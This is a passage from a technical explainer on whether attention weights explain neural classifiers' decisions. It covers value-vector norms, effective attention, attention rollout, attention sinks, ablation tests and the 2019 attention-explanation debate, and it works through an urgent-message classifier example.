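| Subject line | 0.40 | +1.20 | 57% |
| Body | 0.40 | +0.80 | 38% |
| Footer | 0.20 | +0.10 | 5% |
| Total | 1.00 | +2.10 | 100% |

The footer, which the auditor objected to, supplies only a twentieth of the score. The subject line and the body received equal attention but contribute different amounts. The contributions add up exactly to the classifier's average score because the classifier has only one layer and one output.

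### Weights that leave the output unchanged

Different attention weights can produce the same head output. Suppose a message has three tokens with scores of 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of 2, and so do the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token gets the most attention in the first case and the least in the second, but the classifier's output is the same.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights commonly give the same head output in BERT. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the transformed value vectors of the n tokens, so a head's output is aT, where a is the row of attention weights. A value vector in BERT has 64 numbers, so T has at most 64 independent rows. With more than 64 tokens, some rows are combinations of others, so some changes to the weights leave the output the same.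 These changes form the null space of T, which has at least n − 64 dimensions. At 128 tokens, that is at least half of the directions in which the weights could change. Brunner and colleagues also showed that the alternatives generally include proper attention weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1.

They proposed splitting the weights into a part that lies in the null space and a part at right angles to it. They call the second part effective attention:

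a_eff = a − (projection of a onto the null space of T)

For the three-token message, both sets of weights have the same effective attention (0.14, 0.29 and 0.43). These values sum to 0.86, and in other cases some can be negative, so effective attention can't be read as shares of a whole. It is also slow to compute, because each of BERT's 144 heads needs its own matrix decomposition for every input.

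On the Wikipedia data, Brunner and colleagues found that the peak of attention to the separators in BERT's middle layers disappears with effective attention. A sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers also disappears, although periods and commas still get more effective attention than the special tokens. In one example they examined, effective attention to both the separator and the classification token was negligible.

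Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested this on five language tasks, with a version of BERT trained for each. They measured last-layer attention from the classification token, whose output feeds the final classifier. With ordinary attention, the separator was among the two token types that received the most attention in four of the five tasks. With effective attention, it lost that dominance in every task except sentiment classification. Attention to punctuation also fell, while attention to nouns, verbs and pronouns rose. The classification token, however, received about as much effective attention as ordinary attention.

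This conflicts with the norms, by which the classification token also contributed little. Sun and Marasović note the disagreement but don't resolve it. One possible reason is that they studied models trained for specific tasks, which use the classification token, while Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT before such training. The two measures can also disagree about the same head. Suppose a head has two tokens with the value vectors (0.01, 0) and (0, 1). Neither vector is a multiple of the other, so the null space contains only the zero vector and effective attention equals ordinary attention. The first token keeps its full weight although it adds almost nothing to the output. Effective attention drops a token whose value vector is zero, but it may keep one whose vector is short and linearly independent of the others.

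The norm is therefore the better measure of how much a token adds to the output, because the model computed one particular set of weights and added up the corresponding terms, while the alternative weights are hypothetical. Effective attention also changes meaning with input length. In BERT, it generally equals ordinary attention for inputs of up to 64 tokens and differs more as inputs grow, so a comparison between short and long messages could show a difference that comes only from their length.

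### Mixing across layers

Both corrections still treat the vector at a token's position as if it came only from that token. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of it comes from other tokens, using the gradient of each internal vector with respect to each input token. They calculated each token's share by dividing the length of its gradient by the sum of the lengths for all input tokens. The token at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after BERT's first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

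The token's identity is easier to recover after this mixing than you would expect from these figures. Brunner and colleagues trained a simple linear map to identify the input token from the vector at its position, and it was right for 93% of tokens even in the last layer. So a vector can consist mostly of context and still reveal which word it started from. The amount of context matters more for a category table, because the table credits everything at a noun's position to the noun.

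Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. Each layer also has a residual connection, which adds the layer's output to the vector already at that position. Rollout allows for this by giving half of the total to the position's own vector:

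A = 0.5 × (attention averaged over heads) + 0.5 × I

where I is the identity matrix. It then multiplies the matrices of all layers together.

Suppose a second version of the urgent-message classifier has an attention layer below the final one, and a message has only two tokens, one for the subject line and one for the footer. In the lower layer, the subject line attends only to itself, while the footer gives 0.8 of its attention to the subject line and 0.2 to itself. Once we allow for the residual connection, the vector at the footer's position is 0.4 subject line and 0.6 footer. The final layer gives a weight of 0.3 to the subject line's position and 0.7 to the footer's. Traced back to the input, the subject line's share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the footer's is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. So although the final layer attends mostly to the footer's position, most of what it reads came from the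 subject line.

The second method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow that could pass from an internal vector to each input token. The smallest weight on a path limits the flow along it, whereas rollout multiplies the weights.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They then replaced one word at a time with an unknown-word token, recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, and compared these changes with attention. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for ordinary attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the third layer, it was −0.11 for ordinary attention and already 0.70 for flow.

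The improvement nearly disappeared on a more realistic model. The researchers compared attention with gradients in a version of DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The correlations in the last layer were 0.09 for ordinary attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2 across the 100 samples. Rollout and flow still leave out the value vectors, assume that every residual connection gets exactly half the weight, average over heads, and ignore the other computations between attention layers. Abnar and Zuidema describe these as simplifying assumptions and advise caution.

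### Attention sinks

The separators in BERT were an early example of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much attention but pass on little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks. In most current language models, the sink is the first token, usually the marker that opens every input. In widely used models such as LLaMA, it often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. In image models, background patches can be sinks.

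The most common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies an artificial task in which a model must respond when a trigger appears and not otherwise. It proves that any single-layer softmax model that solves this task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token at every position without a trigger. A model that replaces softmax with ReLU doesn't need a sink, because ReLU can set every weight to zero.

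Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, calls the missing ability abstention. Some recent models provide it directly. In gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each head has one extra learned number, b, in its softmax:

a_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(z_k))

Some models add a term to the softmax denominator that takes a share of the attention but has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the output. The weights on the real tokens then sum to less than 1, by an amount that varies from head to head. Rescaling them to sum to 1 hides how much attention went to the extra term, and a head that gave the real tokens almost no weight then counts as much in the average as one that gave them nearly all of it. Other models multiply the value vectors or the head's output by a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1. A token's contribution then depends on its attention weight, its value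 vector and the gate, and the analyst needs all three.

In models without these additions, the gap between attention and contribution is wide. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) measured it in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The first token received 70.8% of the attention on average, but when each weight was multiplied by the length of the value vector, its average was 0.159.

A sink this strong makes rollout unusable without a correction. If every position gives 70% of its attention to the first token, each layer of rollout moves 35% of the other tokens' remaining share to it. After 10 layers, the other tokens together have 0.65^10 of the total, or 1.3%. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would be biased towards the first tokens in models where tokens attend only to earlier positions, but they had not tested any models of this kind.

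Researchers have also asked whether heads that attend mostly to the sink do any work at all. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from three language models. Removing those with the most attention on the opening marker hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They then removed many such heads at once, and also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

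| Model | Heads removed | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 59.7% → 59.4% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 70.1% → 69.0% | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 74.1% → 71.1% | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 65.3% → 52.4% | 7.7 → 20.6 |

At 12.5%, the heads seem nearly dispensable for this test. The Llama model loses 13 points at 25%, so some of the heads in that larger group matter. Sok and colleagues found that a few of this model's early layers have high attention to the marker and still affect accuracy. They used MMLU questions to choose the heads, which may make the MMLU results look better than results on other tasks. Perplexity also rises in every model.

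Selecting heads by their attention to the first token misses many idle heads. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared this criterion with eleven others in 14 models. For each input, they switched off the heads that a criterion selected, and recorded how many they could switch off while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. The average was 4.61% of heads with first-token attention and 12.18% with the best of the other criteria for each model. Picking the best of eleven favours the second figure, but in 8 of the 14 models the best criterion was the average length of a head's output compared with other heads in its layer. In one OLMo-2 model, they could switch off 19.54% of heads using this criterion and 1.46% using first-token attention. A head can spread its attention over many ordinary words and still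 add almost nothing if their value vectors are short or cancel out.

### Value vectors that point in opposite directions

Norms can't detect cancellation, because a length has no direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore add the direction. If o is the output and ṽ_j is the transformed value vector of token j, the token's contribution weight is

c_j = a_j × (‖ṽ_j‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, ṽ_j)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Contribution weights sum to 1, and a token that reduces the output has a negative weight. If one token adds 3 to a sum and another adds −1, their norms are 75% and 25% of the total length, but their contribution weights are 1.5 and −0.5.

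Direction makes a large difference in practice. For tokens other than the first in LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights, attention times norm explained 58%, and attention times cosine explained 83%. These figures partly follow from the definition of the contribution weight, which includes all three factors, so removal tests are better evidence. In four language models, Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero. Predictions suffered most when tokens were ranked by contribution weight, less when they were ranked by measures that use norms, and least when they were ranked by attention weight. The main tests protected the sink tokens from removal. Without this protection, removing the tokens with the highest attention made the models collapse immediately.

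That collapse is hard to explain if a sink only absorbs unwanted attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress other content. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point in a shared direction, with an average cosine of about 0.2 between them. The first token's value vector points slightly against them, with a cosine of about −0.2. When a head is inactive, it still puts a little attention on many tokens, and their value vectors add up in the shared direction. According to this account, the sink cancels that sum.

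Suppose values are one-dimensional, and the sink's value is −0.2 while every other token's is +1. With 5/6 of the attention on the sink, the output is 5/6 × (−0.2) + 1/6 × 1 = 0. With all the attention on the sink, the output is −0.2. The head's output is therefore closest to zero when the sink gets most of the attention but not all of it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found this pattern in the model. As they shrank the sink's value vector towards zero across layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily.

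If the sink and the scattered attention cancel each other, this is consistent with the pruning results, in which whole sink heads could often be removed with little loss. In the example, removing the head changes nothing because its output was already 0, but setting only the sink's value to zero changes the output to 1/6.

The rise in perplexity could have another cause. Su and colleagues describe evidence that a sink adds nearly the same thing at every position, so it acts as a constant in the head's output. The later layers were trained with that constant present, so removing it might raise perplexity even if it cancelled nothing. However, Cunningham and Muça Cirone have more specific evidence for cancellation. When the sink's value was set to zero, the outputs of the quiet heads all moved towards the shared direction of the ordinary tokens.

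Contribution weights have a weakness in these heads because their formula divides by the length of the output. If the sink in the example gets 0.8 of the attention, the output is −0.16 + 0.20 = 0.04, and the contribution weights are −4 for the sink and +5 for the other tokens. If the output is zero, the weights are undefined. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's main tests measure every head against the combined output of the layer, which makes these problems less likely. But averages of signed contribution weights can still hide large effects that cancel. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's average contribution weight is 0.142, slightly below the figure from norms. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it is 0.243, compared with 0.147 from norms, so accounting for direction doesn't always make the sink look less important.

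### Large contributions that carry no information

Some attention sinks contribute a lot. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied image models and found two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention map. One kind has a value vector less than a fifth of the usual length, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. The other has a value vector of normal length, and the head adds nearly the same update to every position, which they call broadcasting.

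The researchers tested both by changing the models. Setting the short vectors to zero had little effect on the final image representation. Removing the attention to those sinks was much more disruptive, because that attention then goes to tokens with longer vectors. Setting the broadcasting sinks' vectors to zero made a substantial difference, but replacing them with vectors from the same kind of sink in a different image changed much less. The update therefore matters to the model but seems to contain little information about the particular picture.

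For a classifier, such an update resembles a constant added to every score. It can make up a large part of each sum, and so rank highly in a table of average contributions, without helping to distinguish one input from another. An analyst can check for this by comparing a token's contribution across inputs. In the urgent-message classifier, a greeting that adds 0.5 to the score of every message, urgent or not, has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.5.

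Newer designs don't necessarily remove the problem. When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with gates, the number of do-nothing sinks they detected fell from 0.25 to 0 per image, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. An attention table for a gated model may therefore show high weights on uninformative patches that do contribute, the opposite of what a reader would expect from BERT's separators.

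### What happens after the head

All these measures stop at the output of a head or layer. A long vector has no effect on the decision if nothing later in the model responds to its direction. In the simple classifier, only the part of the value vector that lies along w counts. If w = (0, 1), a token with the value vector (3, 0) has a norm of 3 and a token score of 0, while one with the value vector (0, 1) has a norm of 1 and a token score of 1. Contribution weights don't solve this, because they compare each vector with the direction of the layer's output, which may differ from the direction that separates urgent messages from others.

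For an attention probe, the analyst can compute a_j (w · v_j) for each token, as in the urgent-message table, and skip the norms. This accounts for the probe but not for the model underneath it, where the mixing takes place. In a model with many layers, each head's output is added to a running total, which later heads and other nonlinear computations use. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to know in advance whether a head with a small output can be removed, so they switched the heads off and measured accuracy. If the company replaced its classifier with a 12-layer model, the analyst could still calculate what each footer token adds to each head, but those amounts would no longer add up to the score for "urgent".

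## Testing the scores on single inputs

In the table of average contributions, the footer contributed 0.10 of the urgent-message classifier's average score of 2.10. That figure doesn't show how the score of any one message would change without its footer. To find out, the analyst has to remove the footer from a message and run the classifier again. For the simple classifier, a short formula gives the result, and the same formula also explains much of what researchers found when they ran such tests on trained networks.

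### What removing a category does

For a single message, let A be a category's share of the attention, and let s be the weighted mean of its token scores:

s = (1/A) Σ_{j in C} a_j s_j

The category contributes A × s to the full score f, so the other tokens contribute f − A × s. Deleting the category takes its terms out of the softmax denominator, and the remaining weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − A), so that they sum to 1 again. The new score is

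f′ = (f − A × s) / (1 − A)

Subtracting this from f gives the fall in the score:

f − f′ = A/(1 − A) × (s − f)

Suppose one flagged message has the same attention shares as the average, and its three parts have mean token scores of 3, 1 and 2. The full score is 0.40 × 3 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 2.

| Part removed | Share | Mean token score | Contribution | Score without it | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
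| Subject line | 0.40 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Body | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 2.67 | −0.67 |
| Footer | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0 |

All three parts contribute positive amounts to the urgency score, but removing the body raises it because the body's tokens score below the message's average and removing them shifts attention to the subject line. The footer contributes a fifth of the score, but removing it changes nothing because its mean token score equals the full score. With a threshold of 1.5, only removing the subject line would flip the decision, and with a threshold of 1, no single removal would.

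The attention share A sets only the factor A/(1 − A). Whether the score rises or falls depends on the sign of s − f. The weighted average of s_j − f over a whole message is zero, so unless all token scores are equal, some tokens score below f, and removing them will raise the score. Attention weights can't identify these tokens because the weights are never negative.

The factor also grows faster than the share. It is 0.11 for a share of 0.1, 0.67 for 0.4 and 4 for 0.8. An analyst therefore can't find the average factor by putting the average share into the formula. If the subject line has a share of 0.1 in one message and 0.7 in another, the average share is 0.4, which gives a factor of 0.67, but the average of the two factors is 1.22.

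The formula assumes that the remaining tokens keep their raw scores and value vectors, which is true when each vector depends only on its own token. In most networks, an encoder mixes information between words before the attention layer, so deleting a word also changes the other words' vectors. Researchers therefore either delete a word from the text and rerun the whole network, or keep the text, set one attention weight to zero and rescale the others. The formula is exact for the second method if everything after the attention layer is linear.

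### Correlations and substitute weights

In three 2019 papers, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a classifier's decisions. In the first, *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks with a single attention layer on seven two-class tasks, and on question answering and sentence comparison. Most of their results concern a BiLSTM, an encoder that reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each word can contain information from the whole text. For comparison, they used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

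They first checked whether attention ranks the words of a text in the same order as other scores do. One was the gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and the other was leave-one-out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. These are the averages for four of the tasks:

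| Task | Class | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, word by word | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| | Positive | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Tweets on drug side effects | No side effect | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| | Side effect | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Sports newsgroups | Baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| | Hockey | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Hospital records | No diabetes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
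| | Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

Attention weights agree modestly with gradients for the BiLSTM and much better for the word-by-word encoder. Part of that better agreement is expected because, with the attention weights held fixed, a word's gradient in the word-by-word encoder is its attention weight times another factor, so the two tend to rise together. Leave-one-out scores don't have this built-in link to attention, and their correlations with it were also higher for the word-by-word encoder, by about 0.375 on average.

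Irrelevant words can lower τ, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. A hospital record has 1,858 tokens on average, so most pairs compare two words that hardly matter, and τ could be low even if attention were highest on the few decisive words. They reply that this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, but that agreement was generally much higher. This is a fair reply to the claim that noise explains everything, but it doesn't show that attention is low on the decisive words, and they leave open whether the rankings agree at the top.

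In their second set of tests, they shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, much of the attention was on the word "waste", and the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Across the tasks, they found many texts in which one word had a large weight and shuffling still made little difference.

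They then searched for substitute weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights that were close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. In the film review, the substitute weights moved attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

The similarity of the vectors could explain both results. If an encoder spreads the same information over the whole text, all the token scores are close to f, and it makes little difference which tokens get the attention. The changes are also small partly because they are measured in probability. Near 0 and 1, a probability changes little when f changes. For example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.016 corresponds to a change of about 0.5 in f. An analyst should therefore record f as well as the probability.

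Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and very different substitutes were hard to find, though they were easy to find for records without diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words identify diabetic patients reliably, and that the prediction drops when the model doesn't attend to them. An average over both classes would have hidden this difference, and so would the correlations, since τ is lower for the diabetic patients (0.38) than for the others (0.44 to 0.47).

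A follow-up tested medical notes only. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, again found weak correlations with gradients, with some differences between classes. For complications after knee surgery, τ was 0.49 for patients who had them and 0.38 for those who didn't. They also replaced the trained weights with weights from a much simpler model, a logistic regression on word counts, in which a word's weight depends on how strongly it predicts the outcome. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

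| Prediction | No attention | Trained attention | Weights replaced at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Type of illness | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The replacement weights often differed a lot from the trained ones, which Jain and colleagues take as further evidence against reading attention as an explanation. But the models clearly need attention, and the replacements worked because they also put more weight on predictive words. The result therefore shows that more than one sensible set of weights can work in the same model, but it doesn't show that the weights are arbitrary.

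### Removing items until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer, regardless of how the encoder produced those inputs. They zeroed selected weights, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk towards zero, which never happened in training.

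They trained their main models to sort questions by topic and to predict the ratings of film, product and business reviews. These models represent a document as a list of sentences and attend to each one. For each test document, they removed the sentence with the most attention and, separately, one chosen at random. Removing the top sentence usually had the larger effect. When only one removal flipped the decision, it was mostly the removal of the top sentence. But in 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal flipped the decision, although most documents had ten or fewer sentences.

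The removal formula helps to explain these results. Because the models' last layer is linear, the formula applies to the predicted class's lead over any other class. If we ignore any constant term, removing a sentence changes the decision only if the remaining sentences together favour another class. A question about sport may have several sentences that each reveal the topic, as Serrano and Smith point out, so losing one changes little even if it had most of the attention. They also found that attention gaps as large as 0.4 often made almost no difference to the effect of removal, which rose only at still larger gaps, a pattern with the same shape as the factor A/(1 − A).

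To test whole rankings, they removed items from the top down until the decision flipped, and counted the removals. They compared attention with a random order, with the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and with attention multiplied by that gradient. Attention usually required fewer removals than the random order. In ten of their 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order required fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it required fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it required more.

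In the simple classifier, the gradient of f with respect to a_j is s_j, which the attention weight leaves out. For the message with scores of 3, 1 and 2, ranking by gradient puts the subject line first, the footer second and the body last, which is the correct order for the effects of removing them. Attention ranks the subject line and the body equally, both above the footer.

The encoder made a large difference. Among the models that attended to single words rather than sentences, those with a recurrent encoder similar to a BiLSTM often kept the same decision until most of the words were gone. The decision flipped much earlier with an encoder that combined each word only with its close neighbours, and earlier still with no encoder, where attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. This is good evidence that attention weights become less informative as the encoder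 mixes more context into each vector.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute what the substitute weights show. They first argue that attention isn't independent of the rest of the network, because a trained component computes the weights and the other layers adapted to it during training. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and chose new weights separately for each text, so they didn't show that any single model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers one explanation of a decision, not necessarily the only one. There are many ways to combine 179 words, the average length of a film review in the data, into the same score.

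They also ran four tests. In the first, they gave every word the same attention weight and retrained the network. On the diabetes records, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on the positive class with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On the two news tasks and one set of film-review sentences, it fell by less than 0.01. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the news tasks. One of these, the hockey and baseball task, had the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's results, so some of the most striking evidence against attention came from a task where learned attention weights hardly improved the score.

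In the second test, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights for diabetes-free records already varied widely between networks, which makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace found very different substitutes for those records. The weights for the film-review sentences were fairly stable.

The third test passed the weights to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that sees each word without its context and must use the weights it receives. These are its F1 scores:

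| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original network's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task.

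The adversarial weights come from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete network to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. This meets their own objection, because one network produces all the substitute weights. On film reviews, one such network reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, though the two sets of weights differed by an average of 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69. For the same change in predictions, however, the weights couldn't move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search. The simple network also did poorly with the more extreme adversarial weights in the table, except on anemia, where the weights had stayed closer to the original.

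### Which arguments survive

Substitute weights that no trained network produced aren't an equally good account of how the original network reached its decision, and the argument about free-standing weights is correct on that point. But the adversarial networks show that the problem remains when a network computes the weights itself. The argument also doesn't invalidate the shuffling test as an intervention. If the output stays the same under every arrangement of the weights, the decision on that text didn't depend on the arrangement. Every ablation puts the model in a state it wouldn't have reached by itself, and it is unclear how unusual that state can be before the result stops being informative.

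The existence of other explanations matters for the claim that the classifier wouldn't have flagged the message without its subject line, but it doesn't affect a statement about contribution, which describes the sum the classifier computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter draw a related distinction between plausible explanations, which make sense to people, and faithful ones, which describe what the output depended on and are the kind an auditor needs.

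The simple-network test shows that the weights identify words useful for the task. It doesn't establish faithfulness either, because the original network could have attended to those words while relying on the same information elsewhere.

The removal results are the strongest evidence from the dispute. They don't depend on a rival explanation, so neither of the two arguments weakens them. They show that a high weight makes an effect on the decision more likely, but far from certain. They also suggest that attention is more trustworthy when the vectors contain little context, the task needs attention, and a few words determine the decision.

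Recurrent networks like these are now rare in language processing, but attention probes apply the same kind of attention layer to vectors that contain much more context than a BiLSTM's. None of the three papers tested such probes, though the conditions that made attention misleading in 2019 are at least as strong in them.

### Whether other attributions do better

Gradients did better than attention in these tests, so another attribution method might solve the problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, proposed a check on the sign of the score. They remove the word or image region with the largest absolute score and see whether the model's confidence in its prediction changes in the direction the score implies. The explanation fails on that input if, for example, removing a part with a positive score raises the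 model's confidence.

They applied the check to nine methods on nine datasets, and averaged the results over three ways of removing a part, which can give different answers. No method passed everywhere. A comparison of variants shows how much the gradient adds to attention:

| Score | Business reviews | News topics | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% wrong | 28% wrong | 40% wrong |
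| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Attention weights are always positive, so they fail whenever the part with the most attention lowers the model's confidence. Multiplying them by the length of the value vector doesn't help, because a length is positive too. Liu and colleagues found that this method was among the worst. The absolute gradient has no sign either, but it made fewer errors because it selected a different part as the most important. The error rate for integrated gradients ranged from 4% with one model to 23% with another. Almost every method made more errors as the researchers added layers to the network.

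This check covers only the highest-scoring part of each input. In the example message, attention times gradient gives the contributions 1.20, 0.40 and 0.40. The subject line has the highest contribution, and it passes because removing it lowers the score. The body's contribution is also positive, but removing the body raises the score. The check misses this mismatch because it doesn't test the body. To report signs for a whole table, an analyst has to test every row.

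Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. It applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline:

Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, it gives each feature the score that feature would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

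Suppose a user wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes within some range around its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls. According to the theorem, no rule based only on the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. More exactly, let the sensitivity be the chance that a rule detects the behaviour in question, and the specificity the chance that it correctly reports the alternative, both taken for the least favourable model. Then

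specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves equality.

An example with one feature shows why. The feature's current value is 1 and its baseline value is 0. Model P's output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, and stays flat after that. Its score is f(1) − f(0) = 1, although small changes around the current value don't affect the output. Model Q's output falls from 1 to 0 over the first half and climbs back to 1 over the second. Its score is 1 − 1 = 0, although its output is rising steeply at the current value. The score depends on what the model does at the baseline, and a flexible model can do anything there without changing its behaviour near the input. The proof uses this to construct pairs of models that behave differently near the input but receive the same score.

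The theorem assumes that the features vary continuously, with part of the baseline outside the range the user asks about, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions like P and Q. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to discrete features that take more than a few values.

These assumptions matter for a text classifier. If the question is what happens when a word is present or absent, the feature has only two values, and the theorem as stated doesn't apply. In the one-feature example, the scores of 1 and 0 correctly show how much the output would change if the feature went back to its baseline. With several features, completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the change when all the features go back together. The theorem is therefore strongest against claims about small changes, such as whether a slightly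 higher laboratory value would raise a patient's predicted risk.

It is also a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the score is wrong for between a quarter and a half of the curves in a simple family with a random coefficient. They also trained networks on eight datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing when used to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler local methods, including gradients, could do better on tables of numbers, but no method did much better than chance on images.

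They also proved that plain gradients are always reliable for small enough changes. For larger changes, they recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. For claims about what a classifier uses, this means ablation. A possible shortcut is to train attention-based scores to predict the results of ablation, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do.

### Tests on language models in 2026

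Recent work has applied the same kinds of test to language models. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by adding a constant to these tokens' raw attention scores in every head and layer. They first checked that the attention had increased. With the largest constant, it rose by 16 to 24% at a distance of five tokens.

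They found no significant improvement in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. The larger Llama model seemed to get worse, but that result comes from only two runs. OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. They conclude that these tokens matter through the information in their vectors, and that the attention they receive mostly describes the process.

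There are two reasons to treat this conclusion with caution. The paper confirms the shift in attention only at five tokens, while many of the null results are at 40 to 90. It also reports the effects as changes in "degradation", which it formally defines in terms of the decline of attention with distance, so it is unclear how directly the figures measure the models' predictions.

They also argue that a faster decline in attention doesn't predict worse recall of facts. In their main example, OPT recalled a name 84.0% of the time at 80 tokens, compared with 58.5% for the smaller Llama model. But attention declined more slowly in OPT, so this comparison fits the view they reject. The results within each model support their argument better, because recall improved with distance while attention fell, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

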